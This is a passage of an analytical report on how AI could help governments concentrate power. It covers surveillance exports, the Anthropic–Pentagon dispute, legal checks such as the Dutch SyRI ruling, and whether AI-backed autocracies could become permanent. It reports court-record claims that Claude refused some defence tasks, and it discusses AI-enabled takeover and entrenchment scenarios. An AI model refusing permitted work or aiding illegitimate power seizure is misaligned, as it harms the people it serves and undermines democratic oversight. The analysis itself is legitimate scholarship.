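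A hospital and a defence ministry can buy from the same company and keep entirely separate databases. Barez and colleagues give no example of Palantir combining its customers' records. They object that trade-secret law hides the technical details, so even well-funded oversight committees struggle to find out which systems are connected. A common supplier probably also makes it easier to merge databases later, because the files already have compatible formats and the engineers know both systems.

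Large cloud companies may matter more than specialist firms, since governments of all kinds rent their computers. Sania and colleagues cite an August 2025 *Guardian* investigation, which found that the Israeli military relied on Microsoft's cloud to surveil Palestinians' phone calls on a very large scale. Microsoft also sells office software to civilian ministries around the world. This shared dependence gives Microsoft some power over both military and civilian customers, but it doesn't give them access to each other's data.

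Shared technology is the weakest form of this link. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) traces how face recognition moved from decades of openly published research to policing, border control, the tracking of Uyghurs and finally target identification in weapons. Sharing a technology does not make these uses one danger, since armies, police forces and post offices also share lorries. It is more worrying when a military system itself moves into domestic use. Barez and colleagues say, though only briefly, that legal proposals in Israel allow the police to use military-grade computer vision in public places, and that a US government audit found federal agencies using face recognition from military vendors without proper authorisation.

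### Cameras for export

A government can also import a system that someone else has already joined up. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected announcements of international deals in face-recognition AI from 2008 to 2021. They began with the sources behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report, searched the websites and press coverage of the companies in it, and added firms from a financial database. After manual checks, they had 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

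China's lead is small when measured by number of deals, and mature democracies bought the most. Among the hundred largest economies, the average mature democracy made 18.2 deals, compared with 8.5 for the average autocracy or weak democracy. Autocracies and weak democracies got about a quarter of their deals from China (2.2 of 8.5), while mature democracies got about a tenth (1.6 of 18.2). The average mature democracy made 2.4 deals with American exporters, compared with 0.8 for the others.

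Rich countries buy more technology of every kind, so Beraja and colleagues compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced products such as robots. By that comparison, autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI, especially from China. China's exports of other advanced products did not go disproportionately to such regimes, and neither did American exports of surveillance AI.

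Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more political unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, they did not buy more of other advanced technologies in those years, and mature democracies showed no such pattern. This suggests that unrest led some governments to buy.

It is much less clear that the purchases then damaged democracy. In the study, imports during unrest coincided with a wider erosion of political institutions, except in mature democracies. But a president frightened by protests may arrest journalists, postpone an election and order cameras in the same month, and his country's democracy score would fall even if the cameras never arrived. The data also record deals, not how buyers used the technology, and they include sales to private firms. They end in 2021, before governments could buy the language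 models that now read whole conversations.

The study's strongest evidence of links between the strands concerns surveillance and administration. Of China's 250 deals, 158 were for "smart city" systems, which include cameras in a package that a city may also use for traffic or other services. One example is a "safe city" service that Huawei provided in Laos in 2015. The study does not show that buyers of cameras also acquired autonomous weapons or automated their ministries.

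This trade is why Carrozza and colleagues expect hybrid and semi-democratic regimes to gain most from AI. They note that interest extends beyond dictatorships such as Myanmar's to Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia, and they see the common factor as governing elites' desire for more control, not a shared ideology. Their claim about hybrid regimes is for now a well-informed judgement. The export study is consistent with it but does not confirm it, because Beraja and colleagues put weak democracies and autocracies in one group. A test would have to separate the two and compare what happened to courts, elections and the press in similar countries that did and did not buy the technology.

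### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Amodei wanted to ban mass surveillance at home and put strict safeguards on autonomous weapons. In 2026 his company, Anthropic, fought the American government over almost exactly these two uses. According to Anthropic's court filing, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Department of Defense began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government customers. In September the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

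Anthropic argued that the most advanced AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatened Americans' privacy. The department replied that a private company could not make policy for the US government, as Dayanc (2026) reports in *US judge rules Trump administration’s blacklisting of Anthropic illegal*. According to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on the conservative site PJ Media, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Officials also said commanders could not be sure that the model would perform a lawful task when needed.

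In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of defence work. The Defense Department formally applied the label under two laws on 4 March, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Rita Lin, the judge in California, thought the proposal treated the company as essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

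Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it notice and a hearing, and gone beyond the first of the two laws, which is aimed at sabotage. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that the government's whole technical case rested on a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government later abandoned the memo's assumption that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivering them. Lin did not accept every argument, and she said the department was free to choose its AI supplier.

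On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in the other case, which involved a broader law covering anyone able to "manipulate" a system. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national-security tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the case depended on its actions rather than its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

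Both rulings still stood in late November. The department could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, while other federal agencies remained free to buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

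The dispute shows that a single contract can govern the use of AI for both surveillance and military force. The same model could serve both purposes, and the phrase "all lawful uses" would have removed the limits on both. The dispute also affected civilian administration, because Trump ordered agencies that had no part in it to stop using Claude, which for a time restricted the software they could use for paperwork.

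A company that supplies AI for more than one of these systems can also restrict how its customers use it in each, as Anthropic tried to do. But this works only until the customer finds another supplier, and the appeals court's ruling makes it riskier for a company to try. The majority accepted that restrictions built into a model can count as a security risk. If other suppliers conclude that they will lose the Pentagon's business by refusing orders, they have a reason to build models that refuse less. That would weaken one of the few checks that could remain if AI replaced soldiers.

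Neither court found that the department intended to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to deploy fully autonomous weapons. A buyer who only wanted to deny a supplier a veto would have asked for the same wording. The case also contains no evidence that surveillance data was passed to weapons, or that anyone planned to do this. It involves one company and one department, and the two uses appear linked partly because the company insisted on naming them together.

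### Where the strands stayed apart

Amsterdam's welfare software, SlimmeCheck, was never linked to other systems. Sania and colleagues found no sign that the police had used its records, and they had access to its model, training data and test results, which they lacked for most of the other systems they studied. When the city tested SlimmeCheck, it wrongly flagged applicants who were not Dutch citizens, or who had non-Western nationalities, more often than others, and it performed worse than the existing procedure. Officials published the results and dropped the software.

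Some police forces also declined to use a face-recognition service that would have connected them to billions of photographs copied from social media. Clearview AI, which built the service, offered police departments free trials from 2017. By 2020 the New Jersey attorney general, the police in Los Angeles and Chicago and many Canadian forces had refused it, according to The Bulwark's *How Authoritarians Will Use AI*. Peter Sloly, a former police chief in Ottawa, recalled that chiefs "voluntarily put it back on the shelf".

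The Los Angeles police banned commercial facial recognition in November 2020, after officers had used Clearview at least 475 times, but kept a county system that searches police booking photographs, according to EPIC's *LAPD Bans Use of Clearview AI Facial Recognition* (2020). The department learned that a small group of investigators had been using Clearview only after reporters asked. According to BuzzFeed News' *Los Angeles Police Just Banned The Use Of Commercial Facial Recognition*, the head of the department's technology division said that Clearview took photographs "from all over the place", which raised concerns about public trust. San Diego's police banned Clearview by memo in February 2020, about a month after the *New York Times* had exposed the company.

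Most public bodies probably did not refuse either. When BuzzFeed News contacted those that appeared in leaked Clearview data, 337 confirmed that employees had tested or worked with the software, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not reply. About six in ten of those that answered had therefore used it. The share among all the bodies contacted could be higher or lower, since some may not have known what their staff were doing, as in Los Angeles, and those with something to hide had less reason to reply.

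These cases from 2020 and 2021 show that police can keep a commercial database out of their work when publicity makes using it embarrassing. But they all concern surveillance, and no welfare office or army was trying to use the same pictures. A connection can also survive a ban. San Francisco prohibited its police from using face recognition in 2019, yet Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* reports that a *Washington Post* investigation found the force had asked outsiders to run at least five searches.

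Some facial recognition bans openly allowed police to use matches from outside sources. Police in Madison, Wisconsin, told The Markup that officers could still use matches supplied by businesses (*Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans*, 2021). Easthampton, Massachusetts, accepted matches from other law-enforcement agencies but not from businesses.

Such exceptions matter because police can ask several other forces to run the same search. Suppose a city's police can ask ten neighbouring forces, and each would agree one time in five, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If half of the neighbours adopted bans of their own, the chance would still be about 67%. A city could close this route for its own police by barring them from using anyone else's matches, provided that officers obeyed the rule and somebody checked.

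## Whether courts, legislatures and elections can restrain a government that uses AI

A rule against getting face-recognition matches from another police force protects people only if someone finds out when an officer breaks it and can act. Other checks on government depend on similar conditions. A court needs a claimant who knows enough to sue, time to rule, and officials who will obey. A legislature needs information and a majority, and voters need a real choice and an honest count.

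### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

SyRI, the Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, compared tax, benefit and municipal records and produced "risk reports" on people who looked suspicious. The Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, several other groups and two private individuals sued the State in March 2018, and the country's trade union confederation joined them. They won in February 2020. According to the Hague District Court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because the use of the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

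The Dutch State had refused to disclose SyRI's risk model, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour if they knew what it looked for. The Hague District Court (2020) therefore could not check the State's claim that SyRI used only a simple decision tree. The judges assumed for the sake of the case that it did not use deep learning, and they struck the law down anyway. They objected to the secrecy, so their objection would apply equally to a government that ran a language model over the same files. But disclosing a language model would help a court less than disclosing a decision tree, which a judge can follow on paper, because even the engineers who build large neural networks can't fully explain their outputs.

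The SyRI law also did not require the State to tell people that it had filed a risk report on them. A report could stay on the register for two years, and the police could ask about it. The lack of notice would have been a serious obstacle if only people whom SyRI had flagged could sue, but the Dutch groups could challenge the law itself. American courts are stricter about who can sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications. This is even harder to show when the government uses secret software.

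The government complied with the SyRI judgment only in a limited sense. It did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants, and Rotterdam and other cities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. But *The Algorithm Addiction*, an investigation by the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports, found that the government had gone on profiling dozens of poor neighbourhoods by a very similar method. The documents the reporters collected listed signs of risk such as being a single mother who had had a baby while on welfare, and officials also analysed water and electricity use. The government announced in November 2023, almost four years after the ruling, that it would halt all these neighbourhood projects (Lighthouse Reports, 2024).

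By then, parliament was already considering a bill that critics called "Super-SyRI". OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that rights groups feared it would allow similar profiling with even more data. The law took effect on 1 March 2025. The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) presents it as setting strict conditions for four existing partnerships that work on problems such as organised crime and money laundering.

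In May 2026 a Dutch state commission found that government profiling had grown and called for an end to its current uses. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee responsible, says in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that nobody has convincingly shown that profiling works, and that research finds random checks at least as effective. In 2023 an appeal court in The Hague ruled that border police may not base identity checks on skin colour, but the government concluded that the ruling applied only to that case, according to NL Times.

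The SyRI judgment was still useful. It removed a law, gave reporters and campaigners a standard for judging later projects, and probably made it harder for ministers to defend those projects once they became public. But the judges could not stop officials from wanting to catch fraud with few staff, which was the reason for SyRI. As long as officials want that, someone has to keep looking for similar systems.

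### The Moscow protester and the judgment Russia ignored

On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram and identified him in less than two days. They arrested him at an underground station a week after his protest. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for not notifying the authorities in advance, and an appeal court upheld the fine.

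Glukhin then went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which ruled for him in July 2023 (*Glukhin v. Russia*). His main difficulty was proving that the police had used face recognition at all, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The judges inferred its use from how quickly the police identified him, the lack of any other explanation and the government's failure to deny it. They held that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression, but they did not forbid police to use face recognition. Cocito (2024), in a paper also titled *Glukhin v. Russia*, reads the judgment as requiring detailed rules and adequate safeguards, above all when cameras identify people in real time.

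By the time of the ruling, Russia had left the European human-rights system, although the court could still hear complaints about earlier events. In a letter to the Russian foreign minister, the Council of Europe (2025), which oversees compliance, found no sign that Russia had taken any measure to carry out the court's judgments since 2022. Russia owed more than €3.1 billion in compensation. The Law Society Gazette (2026) reports that Russia accounts for 44% of all judgments awaiting execution, and that Türkiye, which is still a member, remains in breach until it releases Osman Kavala, a jailed philanthropist.

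The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in Glukhin v. Russia may matter more in Britain, where police use face-recognition vans and the government still accepts the court's authority, than it did in Moscow. Courts depend on others to carry out their orders, and AI did not create that weakness. The Russian government could have ignored the ruling just as easily if a detective had recognised Glukhin from a photograph. The software did change the evidence, because a court can question a detective about an identification but has no witness to call about an unrecorded search.

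### What American lawyers fear

In the United States, legal scholars have concentrated on how AI could shift power within the government. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, argues that AI policing concentrates power in fewer hands, because a commander who wants to monopolise force has to win over fewer officers who might refuse. He also argues that, even without robots, if cameras detect every minor offence, the police will have lawful grounds to arrest almost anyone and can choose whom to arrest for political reasons.

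Police who use AI to detect minor offences could selectively arrest a government's opponents even if those opponents rarely break the law. If a person has a 5% chance of jaywalking, speeding or dropping litter on any given day, the chance of at least one offence in 60 days is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A police chief who disliked twenty local organisers could wait two months and then lawfully arrest about nineteen of them. Each arrest would look proper to a judge who saw only that case. But the system's records could expose the abuse. If it had detected 10,000 jaywalkers and the police had arrested only the organisers, a defence lawyer with access to the log could prove selective enforcement far more easily than she could prove the bias of an officer on patrol.

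Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, thinks AI will strengthen the president in five ways, and that current constitutional doctrine permits all of them:

- AI-enabled attacks could justify emergency powers that never lapse. More than 40 national emergencies were already in force, and courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies.
- Software could enforce every rule. Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor offences.
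- The government could flood the public with persuasive messages, since the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech.
- National-security decisions could disappear into what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box", in which secrecy surrounds software that nobody can explain anyway.
- A model could apply the president's preferences to decisions throughout the government, which millions of officials now make with a good deal of independence.

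Rozenshtein says that today's tools are enough for this, or will be within a few years. His example is the Pentagon's Project Maven, where 20 people using AI do work that once took 2,000. But Maven analyses military video. Running an immigration office or a tax service that way is a larger step, and the slow adoption Narayanan and Kapoor describe could delay it. He also treats two different dangers as one. A president who enforced every traffic rule against everybody would anger most voters, but one who used the same system against a few opponents might not. Targeting opponents seems to me the more likely abuse, and it is the one Tokson describes.

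O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, add two problems for courts. Government software could hide that it belongs to the government, so the victim of a hack might not know whom to sue. It could also complete its task before a judge can intervene. An agency that wrongly stops 50 people's benefits a day will have harmed 700 of them if a judge blocks the policy after two weeks. If software raises the number to 5,000 a day, the same delay harms 70,000, and the judge would have to act in a little over three hours to keep the total at 700. A government can repay benefits, but it may be unable to bring back someone it has deported. Automation could also speed up the remedy, since an automated office can reverse 70,000 decisions in an afternoon if its managers choose to obey the court.

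Whether existing law is adequate depends partly on the type of failure. An order that is unlawful when a clerk carries it out is still unlawful when a machine does, and the judges in The Hague needed only a treaty from 1950 to strike down SyRI. American courts have also stopped presidents during emergencies, as when the Supreme Court ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. *Trump's Impact on Executive Power, Eleven Months In*, written for Executive Functions in December 2025, is fairly reassuring about presidential power in general. It finds that Trump has expanded that power in important ways but is not on a clear path to "radical" constitutional change. It does not assess AI, however, and Rozenshtein would reply that the old limits worked largely because the bureaucracy was too big for any president to control.

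Tokson thinks judges can adapt the Fourth Amendment without new legislation. They could let police search stored video after a serious crime but bar software from reporting crimes on its own. They could also forbid police robots to use deadly force in self-defence, since a robot has no life to protect. These rules would give courts clear grounds to rule against the police, but they would not help a claimant who never learns what the software did, or who wins a ruling that nobody obeys.

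### Legislatures

When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, staff and politicians barricaded the doors. Tokson recounts how a spokeswoman for the opposition grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. Enough members got into the chamber to vote against martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. The legislature had the legal power to stop him but could use it only because the soldiers held back. Armed machines under his sole command would have made the vote much harder to hold.

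Most legislative oversight depends on information that the executive holds. O'Keefe and colleagues list scandals that came to light because employees spoke up, including the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Software built to protect government secrets will not disclose them to a reporter or a senator. But software can keep a complete record, which officials who want to hide something rarely do. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could send live updates to congressional committees, answer subpoenas automatically or even report wrongdoing to Congress. In a reply to Rozenshtein, DiNapoli (2026) says that an AI model centred on the Oval Office could reshape official records, among other things.

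Congress now gets some information about federal AI use. The federal government's inventory lists 3,611 AI uses, of which 1,818 were in operation or being piloted by April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026).

Members of Congress can use a list like that to decide where to start asking questions. The list is of little use for classified systems, which remain in what Deeks calls the "double black box".

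A legislature also needs a majority willing to act, and the size of that majority depends on whether the executive can use an AI system without the legislature's approval. To stop a system that the president already runs, Congress normally has to pass a law. If he vetoes it, two thirds of each house must vote to override him, so thirty-four loyal senators can protect the system. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility that Congress should have to approve individual AI systems before agencies use them for certain functions. The president would then need majorities in both houses before agencies could use such a system, and an opposing majority in either house could block it by doing nothing. But Congress would have to judge many technical systems, and might approve them in bulk.

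V-Dem found that Congress lost a third of its measured power to constrain the president in 2025. This suggests that Congress already lacks the will to act more than it lacks the tools, and better software would not give it that will.

### Elections

Elections need opponents who can campaign, officials who count votes honestly, and voters who can learn what the government has done. Rozenshtein worries about the last of these. He imagines a 2027 scandal in which a presidential AI system sends each voter a different defence of the president. A worried parent in Ohio reads that the investigation threatens police funding, while her neighbour, a law student, reads that it is a partisan witch-hunt.

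His evidence that this is feasible comes from leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose "Smart Propaganda System" monitors millions of posts and writes personalised replies. He says the Chinese government used it to influence elections in Taiwan. In January 2024, however, Taiwanese voters elected Lai Ching-te president despite Beijing's strong opposition. One election doesn't show that such propaganda is useless, and a government that targeted its own citizens and had some control over the platforms they use would have advantages that Beijing lacked in Taiwan.

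In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) expect AI to help voters as well. Software working for a citizen could detect manipulation, explain a complicated policy or organise people against an abuse. They think this would require governments to support open and decentralised access to the best models, and an executive that benefits from confusion has little reason to provide that support.

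Elections are a poor remedy for harm that falls on a few people. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because a model treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but voters soon re-elected much of it. Lighthouse Reports puts the number of parents harmed at more than 20,000, about 0.15% of an electorate of 13 million. A government can therefore lose very few votes by using software against a small group, even after the press has exposed the harm.

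### States, cities and regions

Regional governments can restrain a national one when they control something it needs, such as records, police or the running of elections. Rotterdam stopped using SyRI before any court ordered it to. In the United States, the Supreme Court has held that the federal government cannot order state police to enforce federal law, so federal agencies depend on local cooperation for much of their work. AI reduces that dependence if cameras and commercial databases let a federal agency find people without asking the local police, or if local officers share data informally, as some in California did with number-plate data.

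States can also pass their own AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a single national standard, "not 50 discordant state laws", as quoted in The Daily Economy's *Tariffs, AI, and the Golden Age of Executive Power*. The order acknowledged that the administration would have to act with Congress, because a president cannot repeal a state law by decree. Ko and Stroud (2026), in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, nevertheless see a shift of legislative authority, which became more significant after the administration followed up in March 2026. A strict national standard could protect people better than a patchwork of state laws, but the order called for one that was "minimally burdensome".

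### Reporters, campaigners and suppliers

In the Netherlands, campaigners brought the SyRI case and reporters discovered that similar profiling had continued. Their work required money, existing documents, and officials who obeyed a freedom-of-information law. AI can help with such work, for example by searching thousands of pages for the same risk indicator. It also makes it easier for a government to search its own files to identify who leaked them.

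The companies that supply AI are a newer check, and the Anthropic dispute showed how easily a government can punish one for refusing. A supplier has the most control while it runs the model on its own computers, because it can then refuse requests or withdraw access. Once a government has its own copy, somebody must go to court to enforce the supplier's terms of use, and the only refusals left are those already trained into the model. Lazar and Cuéllar also warn that a handful of firms could gain unprecedented leverage over the state. These firms are unelected, and the power to block unlawful orders would usually let them block lawful ones too.

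### Who would enforce the safeguards

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends on the way to seizing power. But it argues that he could not remove all of them alone, that safeguards which work well would be harder to abolish, and that a leader who never sees an opportunity may never try. The last point is a good reason to adopt safeguards early, but it leaves open who would enforce them against a president who did try.

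The most ambitious proposal is to build government AI that refuses unlawful orders. Someone would have to decide whether an order is lawful before it is carried out, and in the American government that is often the Office of Legal Counsel, whose lawyers work for the president. If the software accepted their opinions as the law, a biased memo would be enough to make it obey an unlawful order. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could instead comply with court orders automatically, which would address the problem Glukhin faced after he won. But the executive would still own the systems and could retrain them. Congress could fund only systems that behave as required, and independent testers could check them if the executive gave them access. Military commanders also reasonably worry that an enemy might learn to trigger the refusals.

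Giving legislatures and courts AI as good as the executive's is easier to carry out, because Congress controls its own budget and needs the president only to sign the spending bill. Courts have often deferred to agencies because the agencies had the experts, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that this justification would weaken if AI gave judges comparable expertise. The Supreme Court had already cut back one form of deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright*. But better tools would not give a committee access to files that the executive refuses to hand over.

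Audits and logs would address the lack of records that nearly defeated Glukhin's case. But the US president can try to dismiss internal auditors, as Trump did with more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. The Strasbourg judges used a method that depends less on officials' cooperation, accepting Glukhin's account when the police had no record and offered no explanation. A legislature could make it a rule that an agency without a log loses the case. Officials would then have a reason to keep logs even if no inspector ever visited. An agency could still forge its logs, so a copy of each entry should go to someone outside its control as soon as it is made.

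Limits on merging data are the safeguards most exposed to lawful repeal, because a later majority can change them. In the Netherlands, a court struck down one system for linking files, and parliament later authorised another kind of data sharing. Keeping records in separate places under separate bodies is a stronger protection, because someone would have to copy the files to merge them, which takes time and may attract notice. Deleting records, or never collecting them, is stronger still, and no court has to enforce it later.

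### Which checks are exposed first

Most of these checks depend on somebody learning what the government has done. If five independent checks each had a 30% chance of stopping an abuse that had become public, there would be about an 83% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.7⁵). If only half of all abuses became public, the chance of stopping any given abuse would fall to about 42%, and if one in ten did, to about 8%, even though no court or legislature had become weaker. These figures are invented, and real checks are not independent, but the example suggests that secrecy does more damage than the loss of any one institution.

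On this reasoning, the first checks to be lost are likely to be leaks by officials, lawsuits by people who do not know that software has flagged them, and emergency court orders against fast and irreversible action. Ordinary software can already cause the loss of the first two. Refusal by private suppliers is also vulnerable now, more for legal and commercial reasons than technical ones.

Elections look sturdier in rich, long-established democracies, as their survival rates suggest, especially where local officials count paper ballots and opposition parties watch them. Courts also look sturdier where governments still obey them and judges can rule on a published law without proof of what happened to a particular person, as the Dutch judges did. Legislatures are harder to judge because they have the strongest formal powers of any check, including control of the money that pays for the software,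 but a majority loyal to the president can leave those powers unused even without AI.

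## Whether an autocracy supported by AI would be harder to remove

People can recover from most bad governments once those governments fall. If AI concentrated power and nobody could ever remove those who held it, the result would be a catastrophic risk that could spoil the future for people not yet born. In a passage Truex quotes, Amodei warns that AI might let governments repress people in ways that would be "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow". Truex told Pan and Roberts he had worried that the Chinese government had "invented its way out of the problem of revolution".

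Autocracies have mostly ended through coups, uprisings, negotiated exits, defeat in war, failed successions or economic collapse. The strong claim is that AI would prevent all of these, so that an autocracy could last indefinitely. A more modest claim is that AI would make some of them less likely, so that autocracies would last longer. A regime could do as much damage as a permanent one even if removing it remained possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid AI progress could cause, gives the example of a global totalitarian regime under which a successful revolution is possible but very unlikely. Humanity would still lose most of the value it could expect from its future.

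The answer also depends on whether the thing to be removed is a dictator, his regime, or autocratic rule itself. A dictator can fall while his regime survives, and a regime can fall without democracy following, as in Iran in 1979, when clerical rule replaced the shah's. Suppose regimes kept falling as often as before, but each new ruler inherited the old one's cameras and files, and this reduced the share of fallen regimes that gave way to democracy from half to a fifth. An average stretch of autocracy would then contain five regimes instead of two. AI could therefore prolong autocracy without keeping any particular autocrat in office.

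### How dictators and their regimes have fallen

Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* examines dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left through a constitutional process such as an election. In the 303 cases where he could establish what happened, members of the dictator's own regime removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

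Coups have since become much rarer. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* extends Svolik's data to 2012 and includes deaths in office and constitutional exits, so its percentages are not comparable with his. Almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s fell to military coups, but coups accounted for less than 10% of exits in the decade to 2012. The share who left amid a revolt rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War, partly because other kinds of exit make up more of the total when coups decline. Still, the most common way of removing dictators had become much rarer before governments had modern AI, and dictators kept losing power.

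When a dictator falls, the regime often survives. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median was only eight years for military regimes, in which officers share power, and for personalist regimes, in which one person controls policy and appointments.

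Personalist regimes have tended to be short-lived, which is some evidence against the idea that AI would make one-man rule permanent. But these regimes have lacked a strong party or a united army to hold them together. AI could plausibly make up for that if it obeyed the ruler and could do the work of both.

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes since 1789, including democracies. It opens with the sentence "All political regimes eventually die", which is partly a matter of definition, since the paper counts giving women the vote as the start of a new regime. Its data are more useful for showing how much the risk of breakdown has varied. About 20% of regimes broke down in the revolutionary year of 1848, compared with 1% to 5% a year between 1880 and the First World War. A generation with few breakdowns is therefore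 weak evidence that regimes have become permanent.

### Coups, uprisings and bargains

AI that monitors officers could make coups rarer even if it replaced no soldiers. It would also help elected governments, because dictatorships often begin with coups. Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of a later book by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, reports that 45% of the authoritarian regimes they studied came to power through coups.

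But the files that protect a ruler also give power to whoever manages them. In his essay *The Weakness of the Strongmen*, Kotkin (2026) observes that autocrats deliberately give their security agencies overlapping tasks and keep the presidential bodyguard separate. The agencies sabotage one another, and the ruler tolerates the waste because a united service could overthrow him. A single AI platform holding every agency's records would help him catch more plotters, but it would also give its managers the kind of combined power he had divided the agencies to prevent. A cautious ruler might therefore prefer several incomplete systems. The links between databases that worry proponents of the single-risk view can weaken a dictator as well as strengthen him.

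Uprisings affect what kind of government follows a dictator more than how often dictators fall. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 45% of revolts that toppled a leader but only 10% of successful coups. If AI mostly helped governments stop protests early, dictators might fall almost as often as before while fewer countries became democracies.

Of the ways an autocracy can end, a negotiated exit would be the worst to lose, because it is the most likely to lead to democracy. Geddes and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of the regimes that ended without coercion, through elections or rule changes by insiders, gave way to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of those ended by a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion.

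A dictator's willingness to negotiate depends partly on what he expects to happen to him. In the same data, 69% of personalist leaders went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. Even when democracy followed, only 36% of personalist leaders escaped those fates. Geddes and colleagues suggest that personalist regimes leave behind no party or professional army able to enforce a promise of immunity. Officers who give up power can return to their military careers, but a ruler with an army of machines would have no comparable option. His surveillance records could also become evidence against him. AI might therefore make him less willing to leave as well as harder to force out.

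### War and money

Defeat in war removed few of the dictators Svolik studied, but it has ended some of the worst regimes. Nuclear weapons already nearly rule out this kind of removal for a few governments. Kotkin writes that Washington can't directly bring down China's or Russia's government without risking Armageddon. AI might protect other autocracies in a similar way if it gave them a lasting military lead, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests how that could happen. Once robots can build factories and more robots, autocracies might expand their industry faster than democracies, because they can reinvest more of what they produce and ignore environmental rules. Power might then shift decisively towards them.

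However, a lead over one rival does not protect a regime from its other rivals, or from the same rival later. Competition also pushes autocrats to import technology, train engineers and trade, each of which gives outsiders some influence. A regime would be fully protected from rivals only if it dominated the world or all the strong governments had agreed to leave each other alone.

Economic failure is less dangerous to autocrats than many people think. Djuve and colleagues find that autocracies are more likely to break down when incomes are low and growth is slow, and that low income is strongly linked to their ending in a popular uprising. But Kotkin rejects the idea that people in autocracies trade freedom for rising living standards. He thinks such regimes can survive with little or no growth as long as they have cash to pay the people who keep them in power. That cash often comes from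 oil and gas, and North Korea has also stolen money by hacking foreign central banks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

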